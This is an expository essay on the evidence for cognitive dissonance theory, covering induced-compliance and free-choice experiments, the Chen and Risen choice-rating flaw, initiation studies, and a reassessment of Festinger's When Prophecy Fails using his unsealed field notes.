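In 1994 Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine had students write in favour of higher tuition fees and asked them how they felt. Students who had been free to choose whether to write the essay reported more discomfort when asked straight after writing than when they could give their new opinion first. This fits Festinger's idea that changing one's opinion relieves the discomfort. In the much larger 2024 replication, though, discomfort did not account for the change of opinion.

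In 2009, Vincent van Veen and colleagues looked for the conflict in the brain. People who had spent an uncomfortable time in a scanner answered questions as if they had enjoyed it, some to reassure a nervous patient who was supposedly watching and others for money. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula were more active in the first group, and this activity predicted how much people's opinion of the scanner improved. But these regions are active in many kinds of difficult or unpleasant task, so the study suggests that something was bothering these people but doesn't show whether it was inconsistency, guilt or the effort of lying.

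### What makes people uncomfortable

By the early 1980s researchers had found that people seemed to change their view only if they had chosen to act, could not take back what they had said, and could have foreseen that something bad would come of it. Cooper and Fazio turned these conditions into a theory in 1984. In their theory, people who see that their action had an unwanted result ask who is responsible. If they chose freely and could have foreseen the result, they blame themselves and feel bad. They then change their opinion so that the result no longer seems bad. For example, a student who may have helped to raise fees can feel better by deciding that higher fees are a good idea. On this account, inconsistency matters only because it often has bad results.

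If they are right, a bad result should be enough even without inconsistency. Scher and Cooper (1989), in *Motivational Basis of Dissonance*, found that students who felt responsible for an unwanted result experienced dissonance whether or not the essay agreed with their own view. (An essay that agrees with the writer's view can still have an unwanted result, for example if it puts its readers off.)

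In *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary*, Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues (1996) tested whether people change their opinions after contradicting them, even when the contradiction does no harm. Participants tasted a pleasant or an unpleasant drink, wrote a sentence saying that they liked it, and threw the paper away. Nobody would read the sentence, so it could not mislead anyone. People who had freely praised the unpleasant drink came to like it more than people who had been told to praise it. In two later experiments, Harmon-Jones found that freely writing such a harmless falsehood also made people feel worse, and that this feeling lessened after they changed their opinion.

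If both sets of results are sound, either inconsistency or a bad result can be enough to change a person's view, but neither is necessary. A defender of Cooper and Fazio could say that telling a lie is itself a bad result, but then any act that people regret would count as one, and the theory would differ little from Festinger's.

Something like this happened in a dispute with Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's. Aronson thought that dissonance arises when people's actions conflict with their view of themselves as decent and sensible. In 1991 he, Carrie Fried and Jeff Stone had students give speeches in favour of using condoms, which the students already believed in, and then recall occasions when they had not used them. Feeling like hypocrites, the students became more determined to use condoms. Aronson pointed out that the speeches had done no harm. Ten years later Stone, now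 writing with Cooper, argued that remembering unprotected sex means recalling an act that could have had terrible consequences.

Claude Steele also thought that dissonance threatens a person's self-image, but he thought people could repair it in a different area of life and then no longer feel the need to change their opinion, even if the inconsistency remained. Steele and Liu (1983), in *Dissonance processes as self-affirmation*, had students who strongly opposed higher tuition fees write essays in favour of them. Before giving their opinion, some students filled in a questionnaire about economic and political values. Those who cared about such values did not change their view on fees, even though their essay still contradicted it, while those who didn't care about them changed their view as usual. Steele and Liu found the same effect with another issue and another value, and concluded that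 dissonance does not involve a need for consistency.

Later experiments complicated this conclusion. Galinsky, Stone and Cooper (2000), in *The reinstatement of dissonance and psychological discomfort following failed affirmations*, found that the discomfort came back if people affirmed a value and then got feedback that contradicted the affirmation. That fits Steele's view. But Blanton, Cooper and colleagues (1997), in *When bad things happen to good feedback*, found that people justified themselves more when the affirmation concerned a quality they had just failed to show, as when people who had argued for something heartless were told they were compassionate. Aronson's account explains this better, because the affirmation reminds people of the standard they broke.

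A need for consistency could also explain Steele and Liu's result. Shultz and Lepper (2000), in *Simulation of Self-affirmation Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, built a computer network in which the only pressure on beliefs was to fit together. The tension between opinion and essay depended on the strength of the opinion, of the commitment to the essay, and of the link between them, multiplied together. With a free choice all three started at 0.5, which gives 0.125. With little choice the link was only 0.1, which gives 0.025. To represent affirmation, Shultz and Lepper halved all three free-choice values, which gives about 0.016. As in the human experiment, the opinion changed a lot only in the free-choice network without affirmation. The simulation isn't evidence that affirmation works by making the conflict less important, since Shultz and Lepper built that in, but it does show that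 Steele and Liu ruled out consistency too quickly.

None of these accounts explains why people find inconsistency unpleasant. According to Eddie Harmon-Jones's action-based model, they do because conflicting thoughts make it harder to act on a decision, and the discomfort pushes them to strengthen their commitment. In *Cognitive dissonance processes serve an action-oriented adaptive function* (2020), he and Cindy Harmon-Jones distinguish this motivated protection of a belief from Fiery Cushman's less emotional account of what rationalisation is for. Their model predicts that people reduce dissonance more when they are getting ready to act and less when they are in a passive state. The Harmon-Joneses and their colleagues have reported both patterns, the second among people lying on their backs. The other accounts don't obviously make these predictions, but the action-based model also allows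 almost any commitment to produce dissonance, which makes it compatible with most of the earlier results.

### Convinced by one's own arguments

The simplest explanation for the change of view in essay experiments is self-persuasion. A student who is asked to argue for higher fees thinks of reasons he hadn't considered, such as smaller classes or better laboratories, and finds them fairly good. His opinion moves a little because he now knows of more reasons on that side.

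This need not be irrational, because a good argument that is new to him is still information. But he should bear in mind that he looked for arguments on one side only, and that he would probably have found some for the other side too.

Self-persuasion implies that people should change their views about equally whether or not they had a choice, provided they think of equally good arguments. Writing more or better arguments should also produce more change, and having a pill to blame should make no difference. The 2024 replication fits the first prediction well.

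Self-persuasion explains the other experiments less well. The students who got one dollar were no more persuasive than those who got twenty, so it is hard to see why they would have convinced themselves more. The people who wrote a single sentence praising a bad drink had hardly any arguments to be persuaded by. Self-persuasion doesn't explain the pill results either. How strongly these findings count against it depends on how far one trusts them.

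### How much weight the experiments can bear

Sleegers and colleagues listed the sample sizes of earlier essay experiments, including most of those above. The numbers of people per group are averages.

| Experiment | What it was meant to show | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Zanna and Cooper, 1974 | Blaming a pill prevents the change | 10 |
| Fazio, Zanna and Cooper, 1977 | Each theory holds in its own range | 8 |
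| Steele and Liu, 1983, first and third experiments | Affirming an unrelated value prevents the change | 13 and 6 |
| Scher and Cooper, 1989 | A bad result is enough | 13 |
| Losch and Cacioppo, 1990 | Unpleasantness matters, not arousal | 15 |
| Elliot and Devine, 1994 | Changing one's view relieves discomfort | 10 and 24 |
| Harmon-Jones and colleagues, 1996, second and third experiments | A bad result isn't needed | 10 and 11 |

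Groups this small are unreliable even for comparing two averages, and many of these experiments needed to show more than that. Zanna and Cooper had to show that choice made a difference without the tension pill and that this difference was smaller with it. If the true effect of choice was 0.51, the average that Kim and colleagues found in 2014, and the pill removed it completely, an experiment would need around 120 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this. That is 480 people altogether, compared with Zanna and Cooper's 40.

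A more basic problem is that the experiments with pills, booths and affirmations tested what removes the effect of choice, and the 2024 replication found no such effect. If the effect is absent or tiny, the earlier experiments can't have been measuring what prevents it, and their neat patterns are more likely to be products of chance and selective reporting. If instead the 2024 students all felt free to refuse, the old results could still be right, but someone would have to repeat the earlier experiments with hundreds of people to find out.

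The 2024 result weakens Cooper and Fazio's theory most, because personal responsibility is essential to it. It also weakens Bem's theory, since an essay written by choice should reveal more about its writer than one written on instruction. Aronson and Steele also relied mainly on experiments with choice. Self-persuasion fits the essay experiments best, partly because it predicts so little. The result weakens the evidence for the action-based model more than the reasoning behind it, since an essay written on request commits a student to very little action.

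In *A trans-paradigm theoretical synthesis of cognitive dissonance theory* (2011), Kenworthy and colleagues compared the main versions of the theory by relating features of past experiments, such as choice and consequences, to the size of the effects. This uses far more data than any one experiment, but it can't correct for unpublished failures. If researchers mostly published results that fitted the version they favoured, the comparison will partly reflect that.

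### Whether anything could refute the theory

Dissonance theorists think people can ease their discomfort in many ways. They can change their opinion, decide that the issue is trivial, deny responsibility, blame the discomfort on a pill or think about something they are proud of. In 2006 Patrick Gosling and colleagues had students in Paris write against their own view of the university's admissions policy. Those who first got a chance to rate their responsibility rated it low and kept their opinion, while the others changed theirs. People may well use all these methods, but this means a researcher who finds no change of opinion can always suppose that the participants used another one. Sleegers and colleagues warn that this could make the theory impossible to refute.

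It was also unclear when dissonance should arise. According to Greenwald, researchers in the early 1960s knew they had better check with one of the theory's leading figures whether a planned experiment should produce any. Greenwald thought that when results were unexpected, dissonance theorists changed their view of which situations produce dissonance instead of questioning the theory.

Greenwald and Ronis (1978), in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, described how far the theory had moved from Festinger's original version. One of Festinger's examples was a man standing in the rain who notices that he isn't getting wet. By 1978 leading dissonance theorists held that people feel dissonance only about things they are responsible for, so the theory no longer covered this example. Greenwald and Ronis thought it had become a theory about protecting self-esteem, much like theories that existed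 before 1957. They also wondered whether anyone had ever shown the original version to be wrong. Its effects might be real but weaker than those of self-esteem, and researchers would need large, careful experiments to detect them.

Evidence can count against parts of the theory. Festinger had also claimed that people actively avoid information that would increase their dissonance, but by 1976 the dissonance researchers Robert Wicklund and Jack Brehm had concluded that evidence for this was hard to find. Greenwald and Ronis considered that hypothesis effectively dropped. The core claim would be easier to test if researchers measured several ways of reducing dissonance at once and predicted beforehand which one people would use. Festinger proposed that the cognition least resistant to change is the one that changes, but this predicts the result only if researchers can measure resistance before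 the experiment, and they have no standard way to do so.

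## Justifying a choice or an effort already made

In the essay experiments, researchers tried to make students feel free to refuse while making sure that hardly anyone did. Dissonance theory also applies to choices that really are free, such as which of two appliances to take home. Someone who picks a toaster over a lamp knows that the lamp had good points and that the toaster has faults. Both count towards D in Festinger's formula, and she can ease the discomfort by deciding that the toaster was much better. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s with the free-choice design, in which people rate some items, choose between two of them and rate them again. For about fifty years, most of them overlooked that people's choices also show what they liked to begin with.

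### Brehm's household goods

For *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm recruited 225 women from psychology classes at the University of Minnesota. He told them they would evaluate products for manufacturers and receive one as payment. Each woman inspected eight items worth $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, and rated how desirable each was on an 8-point scale.

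Brehm then told her there weren't enough of the popular items to go round, so she could choose only between two, supposedly picked at random. In fact he had used her ratings to pick them, so that the second item was at most a point and a half below the first for some women and two or three points below for others. He boxed the item she chose and put it with her belongings. She then read short reports on the good and bad points of four of the products, which for about half the women included the two they had chosen between. Finally, she rated all eight items again.

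Brehm expected a close choice to cause more dissonance, because the rejected item then has more in its favour. He measured the rise in the rating of the chosen item plus the fall in the rating of the rejected one, a sum psychologists now call the spreading of alternatives, or spread. He corrected his figures for the tendency of very high or low ratings to move back towards the average.

| Choice | Women | Chosen item | Rejected item | Spread |
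|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, no reports on the pair | 27 | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Far apart, no reports on the pair | 33 | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close, with reports on the pair | 27 | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Far apart, with reports on the pair | 30 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The close choices produced more spread, but the difference was significant only among women who had read about the pair. Another 30 women received an item without choosing it, and on average their opinion of it did not change. Brehm concluded that the women came to like the chosen item more because they had chosen it, not merely because they owned it.

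### How a spread can appear when nobody changes their mind

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this design can produce a spread even if everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the lamp. Ratings are never exact, and the first time she happens to give both a 5. She takes the toaster because she likes it more. The second time, she rates them 6 and 4. The toaster has gone up one point and the lamp down one, so the spread is 2, but she likes them both as much as before.

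Such errors don't cancel out across many people, because the researcher uses each person's choice to decide which item counts as "chosen". A second woman might really like the lamp at 6 and the toaster at 4, but also rate both at 5 at first. She takes the lamp, and her spread is also 2. The two women's average rating of each item is 5 both times, yet the chosen item has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point. Even if one woman in five took the item she liked less, which gives a spread of −2, the average spread would still be 1.2.

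Brehm made his correction because he knew that ratings are imprecise, but he based it on items that the women had not chosen between, so it could not allow for what the choice showed about their preferences. He also left out 48 women who had taken the item they rated lower, and compared the rest with everyone in the group that got a gift. In a footnote he reported that the ratings of these 48 had, if anything, also moved in the direction that would reduce dissonance. The flaw would produce the same shift, since a woman who takes an item she rated lower probably underrated it the first time.

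The flaw also explains why close choices produce more spread. If one item is rated three points higher, nearly everyone takes it, so the choice reveals little that the ratings hadn't. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings, and found a clear spread after close choices and hardly any after easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, as it did among Brehm's women who made a close choice. When both were unattractive, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts the same results, because people need to justify rejecting something good or accepting something bad.

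Chen and Risen also gave a mathematical proof that the design must produce a spread if ratings and choices both reflect preferences and the ratings do so imperfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the theorem is wrong as stated but holds in a particular case. They think the older experiments are still informative when taken together. Their correction matters for how often the flaw arises, but Chen and Risen had also shown experimentally that it does arise.

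### Ranking twice before choosing

Chen and Risen asked 80 students at the University of Chicago to rank fifteen art prints. Half of them then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the chosen print will rise and the rejected one fall only in the first group, because a choice can't change a ranking that a person has already made.

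The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the group that chose before the second ranking and 1.75 places in the group that chose afterwards, but the difference was not significant. The students in the second group couldn't have been getting ready to justify their choice, because they didn't know which prints they would have to choose between. Their choices contradicted their second ranking 10% of the time, about as often as in the first group (13%). This suggests that they weren't remembering that ranking and choosing to match it, which would have exaggerated the spread in their group.

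Chen and Risen then analysed the same data in Brehm's way. They left out the students in the first group who had taken the lower-ranked print and compared the rest with the whole second group. This gave a significant effect of choice (p = 0.046), although the proper comparison had not.

Each student had made twelve choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters they picked, so perhaps they felt little need to justify any one choice. In a second experiment, 100 students made a single choice before the second ranking and knew they would receive the print they took. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the two rankings and 0.94 for those who chose after both. If choosing had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. So about half of the apparent effect came from the flaw, and the rest may have been a real change of preference.

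### Choices that carry no information

Another way to avoid the flaw is to have people make a choice that can't reflect their preferences. Sharot and colleagues (2010) did this with holiday destinations in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* Participants thought they were choosing between two destinations flashed on a screen, but the screen showed only strings of nonsense letters, for two thousandths of a second. Afterwards, their ratings of the destinations they believed they had picked were higher than before. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings did not change.

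Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person has chosen, and found that people came to prefer faces they had at first rejected.

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried a third method in 2012. They took two items that a person had rated equally and paired one with something the person liked more and the other with something they liked less. People usually rejected the first item and chose the second without comparing the two, and then rated the second higher. Izuma and Murayama pointed out that some of the flaw remained, because the researchers had dropped any set of items in which the person made an unexpected choice. But the ratings still changed significantly when the researchers included all the items.

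The effects in these experiments were smaller than in the older ones. Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that dealt with the flaw and found an average d of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. Kenworthy and colleagues had found 0.61 for the free-choice design in 2011, before most researchers had corrected for the flaw. Sharot's result and an earlier brain-scanning study by Izuma were significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction.

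Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined many more studies. Across 43 experiments free of the flaw, with 2,191 participants, they found a d of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). They got similar results with several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that researchers had left failures unpublished. If the true effect is 0.40, an experiment the size of Chen and Risen's would detect it only about half the time, so their two results are what one would expect.

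This is the best evidence that choosing something makes people like it more, but the studies had only about 51 participants each. Checks for unpublished failures usually compare small studies with large ones, so they don't reveal much when nearly all the studies are small. The essay experiments also had a respectable average effect, but it did not hold up when thousands of people took part in one. However, some free-choice experiments test each person on many pairs of items, which gives more information from a small group.

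### Does the choice have to be difficult?

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a much larger preregistered experiment with real money to test whether simply choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again. They recruited British adults online and first gave them eight choices with an obvious answer. For example, some people chose between a 32% chance and a 27% chance of winning £4.70, with £1.50 as the consolation prize in both cases. Others chose between the same 32% lottery and one with a 37% chance. The first group should take the 32% lottery and the second should reject it, and neither choice reveals anything except that people prefer more money.

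Next, everyone chose between the 32% lottery and a new one, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 with £1.70 otherwise. If choosing a lottery makes people like it more, those who had chosen the familiar lottery earlier should have picked it more often than those who had rejected it. Over eight such pairs, the 298 people who had chosen the familiar lotteries picked them 6.05 times on average, and the 288 who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. People who had never seen these lotteries picked them 6.06 times. The main analysis left out 132 people who had taken an obviously worse lottery at least once, but including them did not change the result.

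This result shows a limit to the effect of choosing, but it isn't a good test of dissonance theory. Someone who turns down a lottery that is worse in every way gives up nothing, so they have nothing to justify. Bem's self-perception theory doesn't predict an effect either, because the extra money fully explains the choice, much as the twenty dollars explained why Festinger and Carlsmith's students lied. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that they did not study choices with a real trade-off.

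In a 2024 paper, *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants made a long series of choices among a limited set of foods. Their later choices were easiest to explain if each food became a little more attractive when they chose it and a little less attractive when they rejected it.

Even a real change of preference may not relieve any discomfort. Lee and Holyoak (2023) note that researchers have commonly treated the spread as dissonance reduction, but a person who compares two prints closely may notice details that she missed when she rated fifteen in a row. Her opinion would then change for a good reason while she was deciding. She might also infer from her choice that she likes the print, as Bem would suggest. The blind choices make the first explanation unlikely, since the participants had nothing to compare, but they fit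 Bem's explanation well.

### Children, monkeys and forgotten choices

If monkeys and small children also justify their choices, dissonance can't depend on a developed sense of self. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. They found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected sticker against the third. These children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time. Other children, who were handed one of the first two stickers instead of choosing, took the one they weren't given 53% of the time. The monkeys, choosing between M&Ms of different colours, also tended to avoid the colour they had rejected.

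Egan and colleagues compared the 37% with 50%, but Chen and Risen argued that 50% was the wrong standard. The child probably liked the three stickers, A, B and C, slightly differently. If the child takes A over B, the likely orders of preference are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. The child prefers C to B in two of these three, so one would expect the child to choose B over C only a third of the time, even if the child's tastes never changed. If children choose partly at random, the expected figure is between a third and a half, and 37% falls within that range.

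They responded with new experiments. In *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* (2009), children chose without being able to see what they were choosing, and monkeys only appeared to have a choice. This removes the flaw, but Izuma and Murayama saw other problems. The researchers measured the children's preferences with a second blind choice, which can't show what a child prefers. The monkeys made ten real choices in their test, and if choosing changes preferences, theirs could have been changing throughout.

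In *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age* (2022), a preregistered study, Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues found that toddlers came to prefer what they had blindly chosen, while infants did not. Other researchers have reported a similar effect in infants who can't yet talk, so it isn't clear how early it begins. The animal evidence is even weaker. *The Phylogenetic Roots of Cognitive Dissonance* (2010) extended the 2007 design to 20 animals, including chimpanzees, parrots and black bears, but any preference against the rejected food would face the same objection as the monkeys' did.

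The flaw also undermines a well-known finding about memory. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues had people with amnesia rank art prints, choose between some of them and rank them again. The patients showed a spread, apparently without remembering what they had chosen, which suggested that dissonance reduction happens automatically. But Chen and Risen's students who ranked twice before choosing also showed a spread, though they had no choice to remember.

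Better-controlled experiments haven't settled how much people need to remember of a choice for it to change their preferences. In the first experiment in Didyk's *Cognitive Processes in Choice-Induced Preference Change* (2025), people were worst at recollecting that they had chosen an item when their rating of it had since fallen, which suggests that remembering a choice helps keep a preference in line with it. But in the second experiment, memory made no difference after close choices, and after easy ones people best remembered the items whose ratings had not changed. The first experiment had only 24 people in each group, and the second had 55 altogether.

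Sharot and colleagues tested people again three years later to find out how long the effect lasts. According to Izuma and Murayama, Sharot's team did not report a significant difference between the earlier choices and the control choices at that point. The control choices also came three years after the others, when people's tastes may have become harder to measure.

### Severe initiations

People may also justify an effort they have already made. Someone who has gone through an unpleasant initiation to join a group, and then finds the group dull, can't undo the initiation, but she can reduce the dissonance by deciding that the group is interesting. Psychologists call this effort justification.

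In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested whether a harsher initiation makes people like a group more. Their subjects were 63 college women who had volunteered for discussions about the psychology of sex. Before joining, a third had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, supposedly to show that they could talk freely. Another third read out milder words, and the rest read nothing. All the women then listened through headphones to what they thought was their group, but was actually a recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, made to be as boring as possible. They rated the discussion at about 98 out of 135 on average after the severe initiation, 82 after the mild one and 80 with none.

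Chen and Risen think experiments like this one avoid the flaw, provided everyone goes through with the initiation. If a quarter of the women had refused to read the obscene words, the ones left would probably have been the keenest to join, so their higher ratings would not show that the initiation made them like the group more. Free-choice experiments have this problem because participants really choose. In initiation experiments, as in essay experiments, participants need to feel free to refuse, yet they must all do the same thing.

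But the initiation might have raised the ratings for other reasons. Reading explicit passages may have excited the women or made them look forward to later meetings. Or the recording may have seemed pleasant because it came after something embarrassing. Pigeons may show a similar contrast effect. In 2000 Thomas Zentall and colleagues reported that pigeons preferred a coloured light that came after twenty pecks to one that came after a single peck. Pigeons seem unlikely to be justifying their effort, but other researchers later failed to repeat the result.

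Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson dealt with both explanations in 1966 by using electric shocks instead of obscene words. Some women thought the shocks were a test for joining a discussion group, and others thought they were part of an unrelated experiment. All of them then listened to a dull discussion. Severe shocks made the women like the discussion more only if they thought the shocks were an initiation. If the discussion had just seemed better in contrast with the pain, the other women should have liked it more too. Self-perception could still explain the result, since a woman who has put up with severe shocks to join a group might conclude that she must be keen on it. Both experiments were small by today's standards. Aronson and Mills had 21 women in each group, so only a large difference would have counted as significant.

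### Conscripts and fraternity members

Outside the laboratory, people who go through hardship have usually chosen it, which brings back the problem of selection. Soldiers who volunteered, for example, may have liked the army before they joined. Conscription by lot avoids this problem. In 1969, the United States drew birthdays at random to decide whom it would call up first for the Vietnam War. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker reported in 2011 that men whose birthdays were drawn early had turned against the war more than men whose birthdays were drawn late.

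*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reviews studies of conscription in democratic and authoritarian countries and concludes that people forced to serve do not come to justify their service as dissonance theory would predict. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds, because most dissonance theorists since the 1960s have held that people feel little dissonance about what they were forced to do. Festinger's original formula also predicts little dissonance here, because the threat of prison is a strong reason to serve. The findings do count against the idea that hardship by itself makes people loyal.

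Students do choose to join fraternities, so hazing, in which members put recruits through humiliating or exhausting ordeals, is a fairer test. Recruits who dislike the group can leave, so those who remain after a harsh induction are likely to be the most committed. This selection could link hazing with solidarity even if nobody were justifying their effort. Yet according to the same review, hazing does not predict greater solidarity. In 2022, Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas published one of the few studies that follow recruits over time. They tracked six sets of recruits through a months-long induction at an American fraternity and found little sign that hazing brought them closer to the group.

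Fraternities with weak ties may haze their recruits more to make up for it, which would hide a real effect. Time may also matter. The women in the initiation experiments had heard only a few minutes of a recording when they gave their opinion, and they could still think that later meetings would be better. Fraternity recruits spend months with the other members and have much better evidence of what they are like.

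## Holding on to a belief after it has failed

It is harder to keep a belief that events have plainly refuted than one that can't easily be proved wrong, such as that a dull task was fairly enjoyable or that a toaster is better than a lamp. Psychologists call encountering evidence against a belief "belief disconfirmation". Festinger thought that people who had given up a great deal for a belief would sometimes hold it more strongly after it failed. His best-known example was a small group of Americans who expected a flood in December 1954. The researchers' own notes now cast doubt on much of the published story, and believers in other failed prophecies mostly did not react as he predicted.

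### The flood that didn't come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she predicted from these messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue the believers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about the prediction in a newspaper. They joined the group, pretending to be believers, and paid several observers to do the same.

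They told the story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). The group gathered at Martin's house on 20 December, and she repeatedly sent everyone outside to meet saucers that never came. Early the next morning she received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press, and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope the aliens came then. The book describes the faith of Martin and the Laugheads afterwards as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

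Laughead had lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings, and newspapers had mocked him. He couldn't undo any of that. In Festinger's terms, the missing flood added heavily to D, the thoughts that conflicted with the belief, and the easiest remedy was to add to C, the thoughts that supported it. Each new convert would be another reason to think the belief was right, so Festinger expected believers to recruit harder.

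The book sets five conditions for this, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, later used to check whether another group was a fair test:

- People hold the belief deeply, and it affects what they do.
- They have committed themselves to it in ways that are hard to undo.
- The belief is specific enough for events to refute it clearly.
- The refuting evidence arrives, and they can't deny it.
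- They have the support of other believers.

Festinger and his colleagues added the last condition because they doubted that anyone could withstand such a blow alone.

The case made the theory famous. Festinger retold it in his 1957 book. He and his colleagues had already suggested that the same process might explain why the first Christians preached so eagerly after the crucifixion, and several New Testament scholars took up the idea. The case also inspired a novel, stage productions and a progressive metal album.

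The book itself gave reasons for doubt. Of the 33 people who came to meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, the authors counted only eight as heavily committed. A writer in Discover noted that the group broke up within weeks, with little sign that anyone but Martin believed for more than a few days. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025) estimates that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the membership.

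### What the researchers' notes show

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan and with UFO magazines from the 1950s.

According to the book, the group made little effort to recruit before the flood was due. But in April 1954 Martin was recording messages that told her to find followers and spread the news. The book also says that none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's August announcement published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Festinger and Schachter also described Laughead and others pressing five teenage boys before the flood date, "pounding, and forcing" them to accept that they were among the saved.

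Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker than this. On 18 December, Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so the book could count this as a response to failure. Kelly objects that Riecken and his co-authors moved the starting point to suit themselves. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book places this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book gives this as an example of vigorous recruiting. Nobody counted conversations before and after that date, so the claim of an increase rests on impressions like these. One of the paid observers reported on Christmas Day that he saw no recruiting at all.

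The notes also show that the researchers took an active part in the group. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". When another member told him that he would guide many people, he impressed her by claiming to belong to two mystical brotherhoods. When the saucers failed to come, he ridiculed Martin's first replacement message and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead talked about everything he had given up. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. "I have to believe." This clearly expresses what Festinger had in mind, but Laughead said it to comfort a man who was pretending to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. This was the message that called off the flood.

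Other observers interfered too. Elizabeth Williams told the group she had dreamt of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as confirmation of the prophecy. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams admitted to being a covert researcher, and a university official got the psychologist to drop the matter. Lyman, who wrote about the files in *The Spectator*, found that the researchers referred to Martin's followers as "idiots" and "pigs".

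The notes don't fully support Kelly's conclusion that Riecken caused the Christmas message. When Riecken wrote that he had "precipitated" something, he meant a scene in the house after he walked out. His return probably lifted Martin's spirits, but she had already produced one replacement message without his help and might have produced another.

Kelly also concludes that the researchers knew their main claims were false. His best evidence is that they misreported details. The book tells of a believer who kept a sealed box and didn't dare open it, but according to the notes, Riecken had given the box to a paid observer. In 1957 Festinger wrote that 25 to 30 people had "believed completely" in the messages, though the 1956 book describes doubters and people who left. These errors don't prove that the three men thought the group had lost its faith. A commenter in an online discussion of the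 paper, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, made the same point about the interference. The commenter added that if Kelly is right, the researchers behaved much like the believers in their own theory, since they met contrary evidence and then tried to win converts. That comparison only works if they had convinced themselves that their claims were true and weren't lying.

### Whether Martin changed her mind

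In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead thought that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly calls Martin's remark a recantation, but Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) describes this move as the usual way religious groups keep their faith. They decide that the event did happen, but on a spiritual level where nobody could see it. When the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, failed to give birth to a promised holy child in 1814, a follower said that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven.

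Kelly reasonably replies that although Martin went on channelling messages for decades as Sister Thedra, the 24 volumes of teachings her followers compiled do not defend the flood prophecy or the message that cancelled it. He found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, but also none that they promoted the prophecy again.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that the book sets a stricter standard. It discusses the followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return in 1844, and does not suggest that they should have given up Christianity when he didn't. By that standard, only belief in the flood prophecy counts, and that belief did not last.

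Martin gave up little of what she believed. Festinger's theory can explain this, since it implies that people change the belief that is least resistant to change, and a date is easier to abandon than a whole view of the universe. But dissonance isn't needed to explain it. A flood that fails to arrive on the predicted day is very strong evidence against the date and fairly weak evidence against aliens, so someone who was already 99% sure about aliens could drop the prophecy and go on believing in them without any bias at that step.

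The dispute reached the general press in December 2025, when Shayla Love asked in *The New Yorker* whether cognitive dissonance was "actually a thing". According to the Harmon-Joneses' post on QOSHE, her article used the 1956 study and the failed 2024 replication to imply that it wasn't. They replied that the theory doesn't predict that beliefs always grow stronger after refutation, or that they stay stronger. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't defend the book, which claimed a "lasting" faith. They are also right that the experiments don't depend on Martin's group, so the theory keeps most of its evidence without this case, which was its best story.

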